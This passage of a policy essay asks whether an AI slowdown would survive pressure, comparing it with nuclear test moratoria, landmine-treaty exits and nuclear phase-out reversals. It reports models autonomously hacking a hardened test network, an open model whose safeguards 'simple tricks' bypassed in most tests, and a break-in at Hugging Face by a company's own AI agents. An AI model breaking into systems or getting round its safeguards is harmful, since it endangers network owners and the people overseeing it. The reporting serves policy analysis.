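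By October 2026, a year after Trump's post, the United States had still not carried out an explosive test. NNSA (2026) announced that on 30 September it had set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests. The following week, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, at China's suggestion. An accusation of cheating has so far led to better detection and possibly some openness. But in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, warned that one American test would probably set off tests by others.

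Practical obstacles have also protected the moratorium. The government needs 24 to 36 months to prepare a test, mostly because of safety and environmental rules that a president could waive by declaring an emergency. Trump's post therefore did not commit anyone to an explosion that month, and officials, scientists and Nevada's members of Congress had time to object. This delay has helped prevent a test since 2025, although slow preparation left the United States behind the Soviet Union in 1961.

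### Leaving the bans on landmines and cluster munitions

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines. Its members judged that the harm to civilians, who make up more than 80 percent of recorded casualties, outweighed the weapon's military use. Russia never joined. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the convention, saying that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons to defend the alliance's eastern flank.

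Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, followed in April. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said Finland faced no immediate military threat but Russia was a long-term danger to all of Europe. Parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

Lithuania had already left the convention that bans cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Its parliament voted 103 to 1 to withdraw in July 2024, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave. The government argued that Russia was using these weapons on a large scale in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia had never joined the convention.

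The war in Ukraine made a Russian attack on a neighbour easier to imagine, and it showed that the banned weapons still worked, since Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. The ban's humanitarian benefit was as large as before, but governments that feared invasion gave it less weight. Almost nobody in these parliaments suffered politically for voting to leave, so R was low too.

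The treaty's withdrawal clause, which was meant to hold countries to the ban during a war, may also have pushed some of them to leave before one. Withdrawal takes six months, and if the country is at war when the six months end, it does not take effect until the war is over. A government that expects to need mines therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead, which other members do not accept as lawful.

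Norway stayed in the convention, which diplomats had negotiated in Oslo, when some of Russia's other neighbours left. It has a short land border with Russia in the far north. About 160 countries remain members, and most of them have no neighbour that might invade.

### Which conditions mattered

Norway's choice suggests that a threatening neighbour leads a country to end a restraint only if the weapon would be useful against that neighbour. Finland has a long land border to defend, where mines slow an advancing army. Nuclear tests were useful to the Soviet Union in 1961 because it had untested warheads and an unfinished missile defence. By 1992 the United States had little left to learn from tests that it could not study in other ways.

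The moratoria that held differ more clearly from those that broke in whether the military had an adequate substitute for what it gave up. Underground nuclear tests replaced atmospheric ones after 1963, and the US stockpile stewardship program replaced underground tests after 1992. The Soviet military had no comparable substitute in 1961, and Finnish commanders did not consider the anti-vehicle mines they could still use a full replacement for anti-personnel mines.

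Verification explains less than Kennedy's speech implied. Monitoring was poor in 1958 and is still poor for very small explosions, yet the 1958 moratorium collapsed within three years and the current one is in its thirty-fifth year. Verification made no difference to the mine ban, because Russia had made no promise that could be checked. The important factor is how much a country can gain by cheating below the level that others can detect. Liang cites a National Academies report that found explosions under 100 tons useful for safety checks and some simple low-yield weapons, which is not enough to change the balance between large arsenals.

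On that test an AI slowdown is in a weak position. A rival could improve its training methods in a few offices without producing a detectable signal like the tremor from a nuclear test, and better methods can matter as much as more chips. It could also stockpile chips and prepare data during the slowdown, then start a large training run the day it pulled out. A country that had kept its promise would need to notice the breach, assemble its own chips and staff, and train for months before it had a comparable model. American companies would be better placed to resume than Kennedy's laboratories were, because running existing models would keep their machines and engineers busy.

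The other difficulty is that a lead in AI erodes quickly. Records from 1,054 nuclear tests are as valuable now as they were in 1992, so stopping first preserved the American advantage. A frontier model loses most of its advantage within a year if others continue development. A unilateral AI halt would therefore raise S every month, whereas the 1992 moratorium may have lowered it.

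## What a slowdown would cost in military and cyber strength

How fast S would rise during an AI slowdown depends partly on how quickly a better model becomes a better weapon. In most military work that takes years, because engineers have to build the model into a tool, the armed forces have to adopt it, and it then has to change what happens in battle. Hacking takes less time, because a model that can break into networks by itself is already most of the weapon. A lead of a few months therefore matters much more in cyber attack than on a battlefield.

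### From model to battlefield

The American military uses AI mostly for office work and sorting intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where its roughly three million staff can use commercial models to draft documents and search files.

The Pentagon started its best-known battlefield tool, Project Maven, in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Maven grew into a system, built by the data company Palantir, that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen and suggests targets. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven had matched the work of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That gain took seven years, much of which went into connecting databases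 and running exercises in which soldiers told engineers what didn't work.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the system at scale. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that AI tools were sifting huge amounts of data in seconds and that people still made the final decision on what to hit. The Washington Post reported that Maven, running on Anthropic's Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets.

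The day before the war began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out and used it in the war during that time. Since the military needs months to replace one model with another, it would also need months to benefit from a stronger one.

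Better models don't fix bad data either. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry attributed a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab to out-of-date target information. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake, but a stronger model working from the same records could have made the same one.

The last step, from a working system to an effect on the enemy, depends on factories. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator programme planned to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, but it fielded only hundreds. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes this point against Amodei, who wrote that a Chinese lead in AI could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Those drones would still require minerals, parts, trained crews and transport to the war. China is already strong in several of these areas, so an American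 slowdown would not change that part of the balance much.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models one to two years behind America's and putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. If China is following this strategy, the American lead in models protects the United States less than it seems to, and the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI is a bigger military problem than a slowdown at the laboratories would be.

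### How far ahead the United States is

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the American lead. Their estimates range from two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open release cuts it, so China looks much further behind just before a release than just after one. Open-weight models and Chinese models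 are not quite the same group, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed by four months on average on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task a model can complete, timed by how long the work takes a skilled person. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length that closed models manage doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

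5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, puts the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months even without a slowdown. That seems unlikely, since Raschka's lags show no such convergence. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

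The lead looks longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind when the questions were public and 8 to 10 months behind when they were private. This is probably because developers train towards the public tests, deliberately or not, so public scores overstate the abilities of those trying hardest to catch up.

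The lead also looks longer in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. One of AISI's two methods used 70 short tasks in fields such as cryptography and breaking into websites. The Decoder reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a Claude model from February on these tasks.

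All of these comparisons use models that people outside the companies can test. Laboratories in both countries also have unreleased models, and a government might well get those first. Outsiders don't know how large the gap is between the best unreleased American and Chinese models.

America's lead is much larger in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of one of China's biggest AI data centres, uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's comparison in November put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies more than a million H100s there. The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and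 gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these estimates put Huawei's output of computing power at about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1 percent in 2028.

China is only a few months behind the United States, despite having so little computing power. Chinese companies can rent or smuggle some foreign chips, and American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers. But a large part of the explanation is probably that following takes less computing power than leading. A laboratory that already knows a method works can skip the failed experiments, and it can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

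The chips would still matter in a conflict, because they determine how many copies of a model a country can run. A limit on chips would give up this American advantage and is much harder to defend on security grounds than a limit on training, which would leave the advantage intact.

### Cyber attack

The strongest case for military urgency comes from a test AISI ran in November. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, follows many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike the earlier networks, contains no planted weaknesses.

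AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute had spent five months on Zero Energy, and its chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

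The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also switched off, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the result. But an intelligence agency using its own country's model would have the safeguards switched off too.

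If Chinese models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra should appear around June 2027. Until then, the United States and its allies can use the American models to find and close holes in their own systems. Anthropic tried this in the spring by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September anyone could download a model that also builds complete attacks. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, and sells the safeguarded alternative, but a US government assessment twelve days earlier also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable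 open-weight model for hacking.

A lead in cyber gives defenders time to prepare, and a slowdown that China didn't match would shorten that time. Defenders already struggle to use the time they have. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Users could have had files and passwords stolen just by opening a malicious web page. A second-rate model was enough to exploit faults that Firefox's makers had already repaired, and a better American model would have helped only if the repairs had reached users faster.

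Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will keep this advantage for a while because defenders can't yet let AI act as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But real damage has lagged behind the test results. At the start of November, officials had seen a surge in discovered vulnerabilities but no matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

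### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Trump thinks the United States leads China in AI and would lose that lead by slowing down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open model on which everyone else builds. China is ahead in open models, since people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would hurt America in both contests, because nobody can inspect or recall an open model once it is released.

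Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. By most measures, that lead is three to seven months, so unless China also slows, his rule does not allow the extra year or two he wants.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that China would slow too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies distil American models and steal American methods, so if American models improve more slowly, there is less to copy. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let L be the American lead in months, s the speed of American progress during the slowdown and c the speed of Chinese progress, both as fractions of the American speed before it. The lead is gone after

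t = L / (c − s)

months. With a four-month lead and American progress at half speed, China draws level in eight months if it keeps up its present pace (c = 1). If losing American models to copy cuts its pace to 0.7, it takes 20 months. If its pace also falls to half, it never catches up.

Nobody has measured c. It presumably wouldn't fall at once, since a Chinese lab four months behind can still learn from better American models. It should fall as the gap closes, because a lab can't overtake its rivals by copying them. To pull ahead, China would need its own ideas and its own chips, and it is weak in chips. *America First*, an essay from August, goes further and asks whether the United States could slow down alone, arguing that no other country can produce a frontier model.

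This reply is weakest on AI that does AI research. A Chinese laboratory that had nearly caught up could use its model without limit to build a successor, while American laboratories were holding theirs back. One option Lifland and colleagues propose would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. By most measures, Chinese researchers would then be working with better models than American researchers. The Americans would have many more chips, which might make up for the difference, but this is a serious disadvantage. A three-month delay would not have the same problem.

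Bauschard doubts that either side has said what the race is for. He argues that a lead matters if it lets one country do something to the other that it can't counter, such as disabling its weapons through a network, and that ranking first is no evidence of this. He still thinks the United States can't stop while China continues. His argument about leads is persuasive for drones but much less so for hacking, where Zero Energy is close to the kind of specific capability he asks for.

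The Chinese government called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported, although Trump said that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. He was probably reacting to Amodei's remarks about the danger of a Chinese lead. A spokesperson's words are also poor evidence of what China's leaders would do if America slowed. Those leaders are at least worried about the technology, since the Communist Party's top intelligence official has warned about American AI models in terms similar to those used by Western agencies.

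### Sabotage as a substitute for speed

A country that fears a rival's AI project could attack it instead of trying to outpace it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, base a theory of deterrence on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence, or risk losing control of it, because either could be fatal to everyone else. A threatened state could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Because all the great powers can do this, the paper argues, each should hesitate to race for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

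If they are right, S is smaller than Trump thinks. The United States could slow down and still stop a Chinese dash for superintelligence by sabotage, as long as it could see it coming. But the theory works less well than the nuclear deterrence it is modelled on, because a missile launch is obvious, whereas a research programme approaches superintelligence gradually, and much of the work could be spread over ordinary data centres that also serve paying customers. A government would have to decide whether to attack on the basis of uncertain intelligence, and might attack too late or when there was no need.

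The same logic makes a large American lead dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A slowdown would reduce this risk, a security benefit that people warning about China usually leave out. Estimating the size of that benefit means guessing what Chinese leaders believe. If Astral Codex Ten is right that they are content to be a year or two behind, they don't expect superintelligence soon and have little reason to strike first.

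### What could trigger a reversal

A Chinese model that appeared to match the best American one would put a slowdown under immediate pressure, even if it were actually behind. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, although R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. During a slowdown the American frontier would be moving slowly, so an ordinary Chinese release could take first place in a public ranking. Officials would then have only days to explain that private tests or unreleased American models showed the United States was still ahead. This is the most likely of the triggers because it requires no hostile act, only a competitor that keeps releasing models every few months.

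A major cyberattack could strengthen or weaken the case for a slowdown, depending on who carried it out. The break-in at Hugging Face raised B, the perceived benefit of a slowdown, because the attackers were an American company's own agents. An attack on the power grid that Washington traced to the Chinese government would raise S instead, and the president would face demands for stronger models to defend the country and retaliate. Attribution would be slow and disputed, especially if the attacker had used a model that anyone can download. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years, about as long as some proposed slowdowns would last.

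A war, most obviously one over Taiwan, would put the strongest pressure on a slowdown, even though it would provide the weakest military reason to end one. A new frontier model takes months to train, and the armed forces would need longer to put it to use, so it would probably arrive too late for a short war. In the first weeks, commanders would want more copies of the models they already had, and a well-designed limit would allow that. But a president at war is unlikely to keep a restriction that generals or chief executives describe as a handicap, and could probably suspend it as commander-in-chief without waiting for Congress.

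## Why some nuclear power phase-outs were reversed in energy shortages

A war can also put pressure on a restriction in countries outside the fighting by cutting off something they import. This loss of supply is U in the inequality, and nuclear power offers the clearest record of its effects. From 1980 onwards, several governments adopted phase-outs, which were plans to close their reactors on a schedule and build no new ones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then cut Europe's gas supply and raised electricity prices far beyond Europe. Governments that had planned to shut working reactors had to reconsider whether they could do without them.

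| Place | Restriction | Shock | Response | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2003 law closing reactors after 40 years and banning new ones | Gas crisis of 2022 | Ten more years for two of seven reactors | Parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025; five reactors have closed |
| Sweden | 1980 referendum, after which parliament set 2010 as the end date | No single shortage; climate policy, then high power prices in 2022 | Votes in 2010 and 2023 to allow new reactors | Six old reactors still run; no new one has opened |
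| Japan | Shutdown of all reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident | Cost of imported fuel from 2011, and again in 2022 | Restarts from 2015 | At least 15 of 54 reactors have restarted |
| California | 2016 agreement to close the Diablo Canyon plant by 2025 | Blackouts in 2020, tight supply in 2022 | 2022 law with a state loan of up to $1.4 billion | State law lets the plant run until 2030 |
| Germany | 2002 law; a 2011 law set the end of 2022 as the final date | Gas crisis of 2022 | Three and a half extra months for three reactors | All closed by April 2023; dismantling continues |

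### Reactors that were still running

Diablo Canyon was the easiest case because its reactors were still running. Its owner, the utility PG&E, had agreed with unions and environmental groups in 2016 to close the plant when its licences expired in 2024 and 2025. The agreement included payments to persuade workers to stay until the end, so in 2022 PG&E still had the staff to run both reactors. The legislature offered the loan and extended the closing dates to 2029 and 2030. It kept California's 1976 moratorium on new reactors, since new reactors could not have helped for a decade or more.

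Belgium began weakening its phase-out law well before Russia invaded Ukraine. Parliament amended it in 2013 and 2015 to give the oldest reactors ten more years. After the invasion, the government negotiated another ten years for the two youngest, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, with their operator, Electrabel, a subsidiary of the French company Engie. The state took a half share in the two reactors and accepted responsibility for Engie's nuclear waste in return for €15 billion. Both reactors returned to service in 2025 after long safety overhauls. In May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*.

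The other five reactors closed anyway. One shut in September 2022, at the height of the gas crisis, and another in January 2023. Two more closed in late 2025, months after parliament had repealed the law requiring their closure, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026). Their operator had planned for closure, and changing the law did not provide the safety work and investment needed to keep them running.

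Sweden's reversal has produced even less electricity so far. In 2010 parliament allowed companies to replace old reactors at existing sites, and in 2023 it removed the limit of ten reactors. But between 2015 and 2020 utilities closed four old reactors because low power prices and a tax on reactor capacity had made them unprofitable. The coalition that took office in 2022 promised to look into restarting two of them, Ringhals 1 and 2, but neither has restarted. The first new reactors are unlikely to open before the mid-2030s.

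### Reactors that stood idle

Japan never passed a law to close its reactors. After the Fukushima accident they shut one by one for inspection, and by May 2012 all were idle. The government planned to give up nuclear power in the 2030s, but it lost an election that December and its successor dropped the plan. Meanwhile the country was paying more than 3 trillion yen (about $30 billion) a year for extra imported fuel. Utilities kept most of the plants maintained and staffed because they expected to use them again.

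Even so, Japan's first lasting restart came only in August 2015, and 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. Each had to meet new safety standards, win the consent of local politicians and often survive a lawsuit. In August 2022, with fuel prices high again, the government called for faster restarts. A 2023 law lets operators exclude idle years from a reactor's 60-year limit. Reversing the restriction was therefore easy in national politics, but restarting the reactors was slow.

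Austria's Zwentendorf reactor is the exception among idle plants. It was already finished when voters rejected it in November 1978, by 50.5 percent to 49.5, and parliament then banned nuclear power. The second oil shock began within months. The owners kept it in working order until 1985, when a last attempt in parliament to lift the ban failed, and the plant never ran. The referendum raised R, the political cost of reversal, enough to outweigh the advantage of having a finished power station, although Austria also had plenty of hydroelectric power and so a lower U than most countries.

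### Why Germany closed its last reactors

Germany had reversed its nuclear policy twice before the gas crisis. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the utilities and made it law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself a few months later, after Fukushima. It closed eight reactors at once and set closing dates for the rest, the last of them 31 December 2022. After that the argument seemed settled. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities €2.4 billion in compensation, and they dropped their lawsuits. In a paper dated 9 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the environment ministry wrote that no serious political force wanted a long extension (BMUV, 2022).

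The three reactors still running in Germany, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, could supply about 5 percent of the country's electricity. On 7 March 2022, the economy and environment ministries advised against keeping them running (BMWK/BMUV, *Prüfung des Weiterbetriebs von Atomkraftwerken aufgrund des Ukraine-Kriegs*, 2022). Most of their reasons came from Germany's eleven years of preparing to shut its reactors down.

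Fuel was the most immediate problem. The operators had timed their last fuel to run out at the end of 2022 and held no spares. Lowering the power in summer could stretch the fuel into early 2023, but this would only move electricity production from summer to winter. New fuel normally takes 18 to 24 months to order, make and approve. The ministries thought 12 to 15 months might be possible, which meant new fuel would be available in autumn 2023 at the earliest.

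The plants were also short of people and parts. Many workers had signed early-retirement contracts. Training new control-room staff usually takes two to three years, and the training centre in Essen had also planned for the end of nuclear power, according to BMUV's *Laufzeitverlängerungen deutscher Atomkraftwerke* (2022). The operators had let their spare-parts stocks shrink, and some manufacturers had lost interest in making the parts.

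Safety reviews and licences were further obstacles. International standards require a full safety review every ten years, but German law had exempted reactors due to close within three years of the deadline, so the last reviews dated from 2009. An expert paper for the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, estimated that a new review would take about five years. The three reactors that closed at the end of 2021 had also lost their right to operate. The ministries thought that restoring it would amount to licensing a new plant, under a standard that old reactors cannot meet.

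The German utilities did not press for an extension either. They told the ministries that it would pay only if it lasted at least three to five years, and that the state would then have to act as a "quasi-owner" and take over the costs and the legal risk. Unlike encryption companies, which had lobbied for years to escape their restriction, the utilities had believed in the phase-out, arranged their business around it and taken the compensation, so the lost income, I, was already small when the shock came. In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, too, people who are sure that the government will keep its word make it easier for the government to do so.

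Critics of this assessment had a case. KernD (2022), the nuclear industry's association, said the ministries had listed obstacles instead of looking for solutions because they wanted, for political reasons, to keep the final date. KernD also argued that deleting the date from the law would restore the original licences. The research service of the Bundestag broadly agreed that the running reactors would need no new licence, though European law might require an environmental assessment. Clean Energy Wire's *Extending nuclear plants' runtime not advisable, German govt concludes* pointed out that the Greens, a party that grew out of the anti-nuclear movement, ran both ministries.

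The reactors could add nothing in the first winter because of the fuel shortage, but closing them for good was a political choice. Operators who ordered fuel in March 2022 could have had it by late 2023. The Free Democrats, the smallest party in the governing coalition, wanted to run all three reactors well into 2024. The Greens would accept only keeping two on standby until mid-April 2023, and refused to buy new fuel. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, overruled both and ordered all three to run until 15 April 2023. By then, two-thirds of Germans surveyed favoured running the reactors longer, according to the German broadcaster DW.

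Comparison with Belgium suggests that the time left before closure mattered as much as which party was in charge. Greens also held the energy ministry in Belgium, yet they agreed in March 2022 to extend two reactors. Those reactors had more than three years left to run, enough time to order fuel and arrange the overhaul, while Germany's had less than ten months.

It also mattered whether lifting the restriction would relieve the shortage. The ministries argued that the reactors would mostly replace coal, not gas, because gas was so expensive that gas-fired power stations hardly ran. They underestimated the use of gas, which still supplied more than a tenth of German electricity in 2022. Germany kept its restriction on the reactors, which it could not restart quickly, but suspended the one on coal plants that it had already retired into a reserve. Those plants still had fuel and crews and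 could restart quickly, so the government brought them back to the market that year. It closed most of them for good in spring 2024.

### What the exit cost

Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, has called the phase-out "a serious strategic mistake" that left Germany without enough generating capacity. He said that keeping prices acceptable would take permanent subsidies from the federal budget, according to *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026), published by Foro Nuclear, the Spanish nuclear industry's association. Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout* quotes him calling the country's energy transition the most expensive in the world. That transition includes much more than the closure of three reactors, such as two decades of subsidies for wind and solar power.

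The ministries' own figures give a rough measure of the damage to the climate. They expected the three reactors to produce about 30 terawatt-hours a year, mostly in place of coal. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the loss is

30 million MWh × 0.9 tonnes = 27 million tonnes a year,

or about 4 percent of Germany's emissions. The true figure is probably lower, because German demand fell in 2023 and the country imported more electricity. Opponents of nuclear power count other costs. Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister, said that the technology had already cost taxpayers billions, as DW reported.

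### The Hormuz crisis of 2026

The war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil and gas. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). The International Energy Agency found that many governments had extended the lives of reactors or strengthened plans for new ones, and that some were reconsidering restrictions.

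Germany did not reopen its reactors in response to the crisis. In March Merz said that he regretted the phase-out but that undoing it was impossible. His Social Democratic partners oppose a reversal, so his party would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to work. Defence24 reported that Germany turned to gas and possibly coal instead. Coal could remain a fallback in energy crises elsewhere too, according to the agency's outlook, as reported in *Iran war energy shock boosts solar and nuclear power* (Delgado and Arasu, 2026).

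Dismantling had gone further by then. In October 2025 the utility RWE blew up two 160-metre cooling towers at Gundremmingen, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout irreversible but experts disagree* (2026). Former plant managers wrote to Merz in June that the recently closed reactors could still run again if the demolition stopped. They relied on a report in which the Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia counted up to 14 reactors worth modernising. The managers conceded that the operators had no interest in restarting them under current rules, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Whether the phase-out is irreversible therefore depends on politics as well as engineering, but each demolished tower makes a restart technically harder.

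In April 2026 the Belgian government opened talks to buy all seven of the country's reactors from Engie, and work to dismantle them stopped immediately. Engie had been weeks away from removing control equipment at Tihange 1, one of the likeliest candidates for a restart, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgian government and Engie negotiate takeover of all nuclear reactors*. The two sides still disagree about the price and have set a deadline of 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to nationalise the plants if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). He may have moved faster because of the war, but his coalition had announced in February 2025, a year before the war began, that it planned to extend reactor lives.

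Sweden, Japan and California had loosened their limits on nuclear power before the war, so there was less for the war to change. In January 2026, a month before the fighting started, the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident.

### What counts as an idle reactor in AI

A shortage most easily reverses a restriction when the restricted technology already exists and has been kept in working order. The closest match in AI is a finished model that a company is holding back, since the company has already paid for the training and can release the model to customers in a day. When export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in the summer of 2026, they were back within weeks. A government that limited only the release or use of strong models would be in a similar position to one keeping fully fuelled reactors switched off, and a large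 cyberattack or the release of a good Chinese model would make that policy hard to defend. If a slowdown left chips unused, they would be idle capacity too.

A limit on training new models would leave AI companies in much the same position as PG&E, with their machines running and their staff in place. Unlike the German utilities, most would want to resume training. Training a new model would take months, a short wait compared with the 18 to 24 months needed to get reactor fuel or the time needed to prepare a nuclear test.

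AI has no obvious equivalent to blowing up a cooling tower. A company could delete a model's weights, but it might have kept a copy, and the people who trained the model would still know how to do it. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, whereas a Japanese reactor can stand idle for ten and still have decades of use left. But a two-year slowdown would end long before the loss of chips made much difference.

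Limits on building new data centres and power plants would hold better in a sudden emergency, because lifting them would add no capacity for a year or more and so would do little for a president looking for quick relief. California left its moratorium on new reactors in place for the same reason. But, as with New York's moratorium, laboratories could keep training in the buildings they already have.

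Germany's route would also suit a slowdown badly, because a slowdown is meant to let development continue rather than end it permanently, as a phase-out does. Making resumption physically impossible would defeat that purpose and leave a government unable to change course if the danger proved smaller than it had feared or a rival pulled ahead. Merz has been unable to reverse Germany's phase-out since he took office.

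## How chips, allies, minerals and power could force a reversal

American AI data centres depend on many foreign suppliers, including Chinese refineries, a Dutch machine maker, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer and Korean memory plants. A slowdown would reduce most of these suppliers' income, but only a few could retaliate against the United States. China could do the most damage. After it restricted mineral exports in 2025, the American government withdrew several restrictions on technology within months.

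### From the mine to the power station

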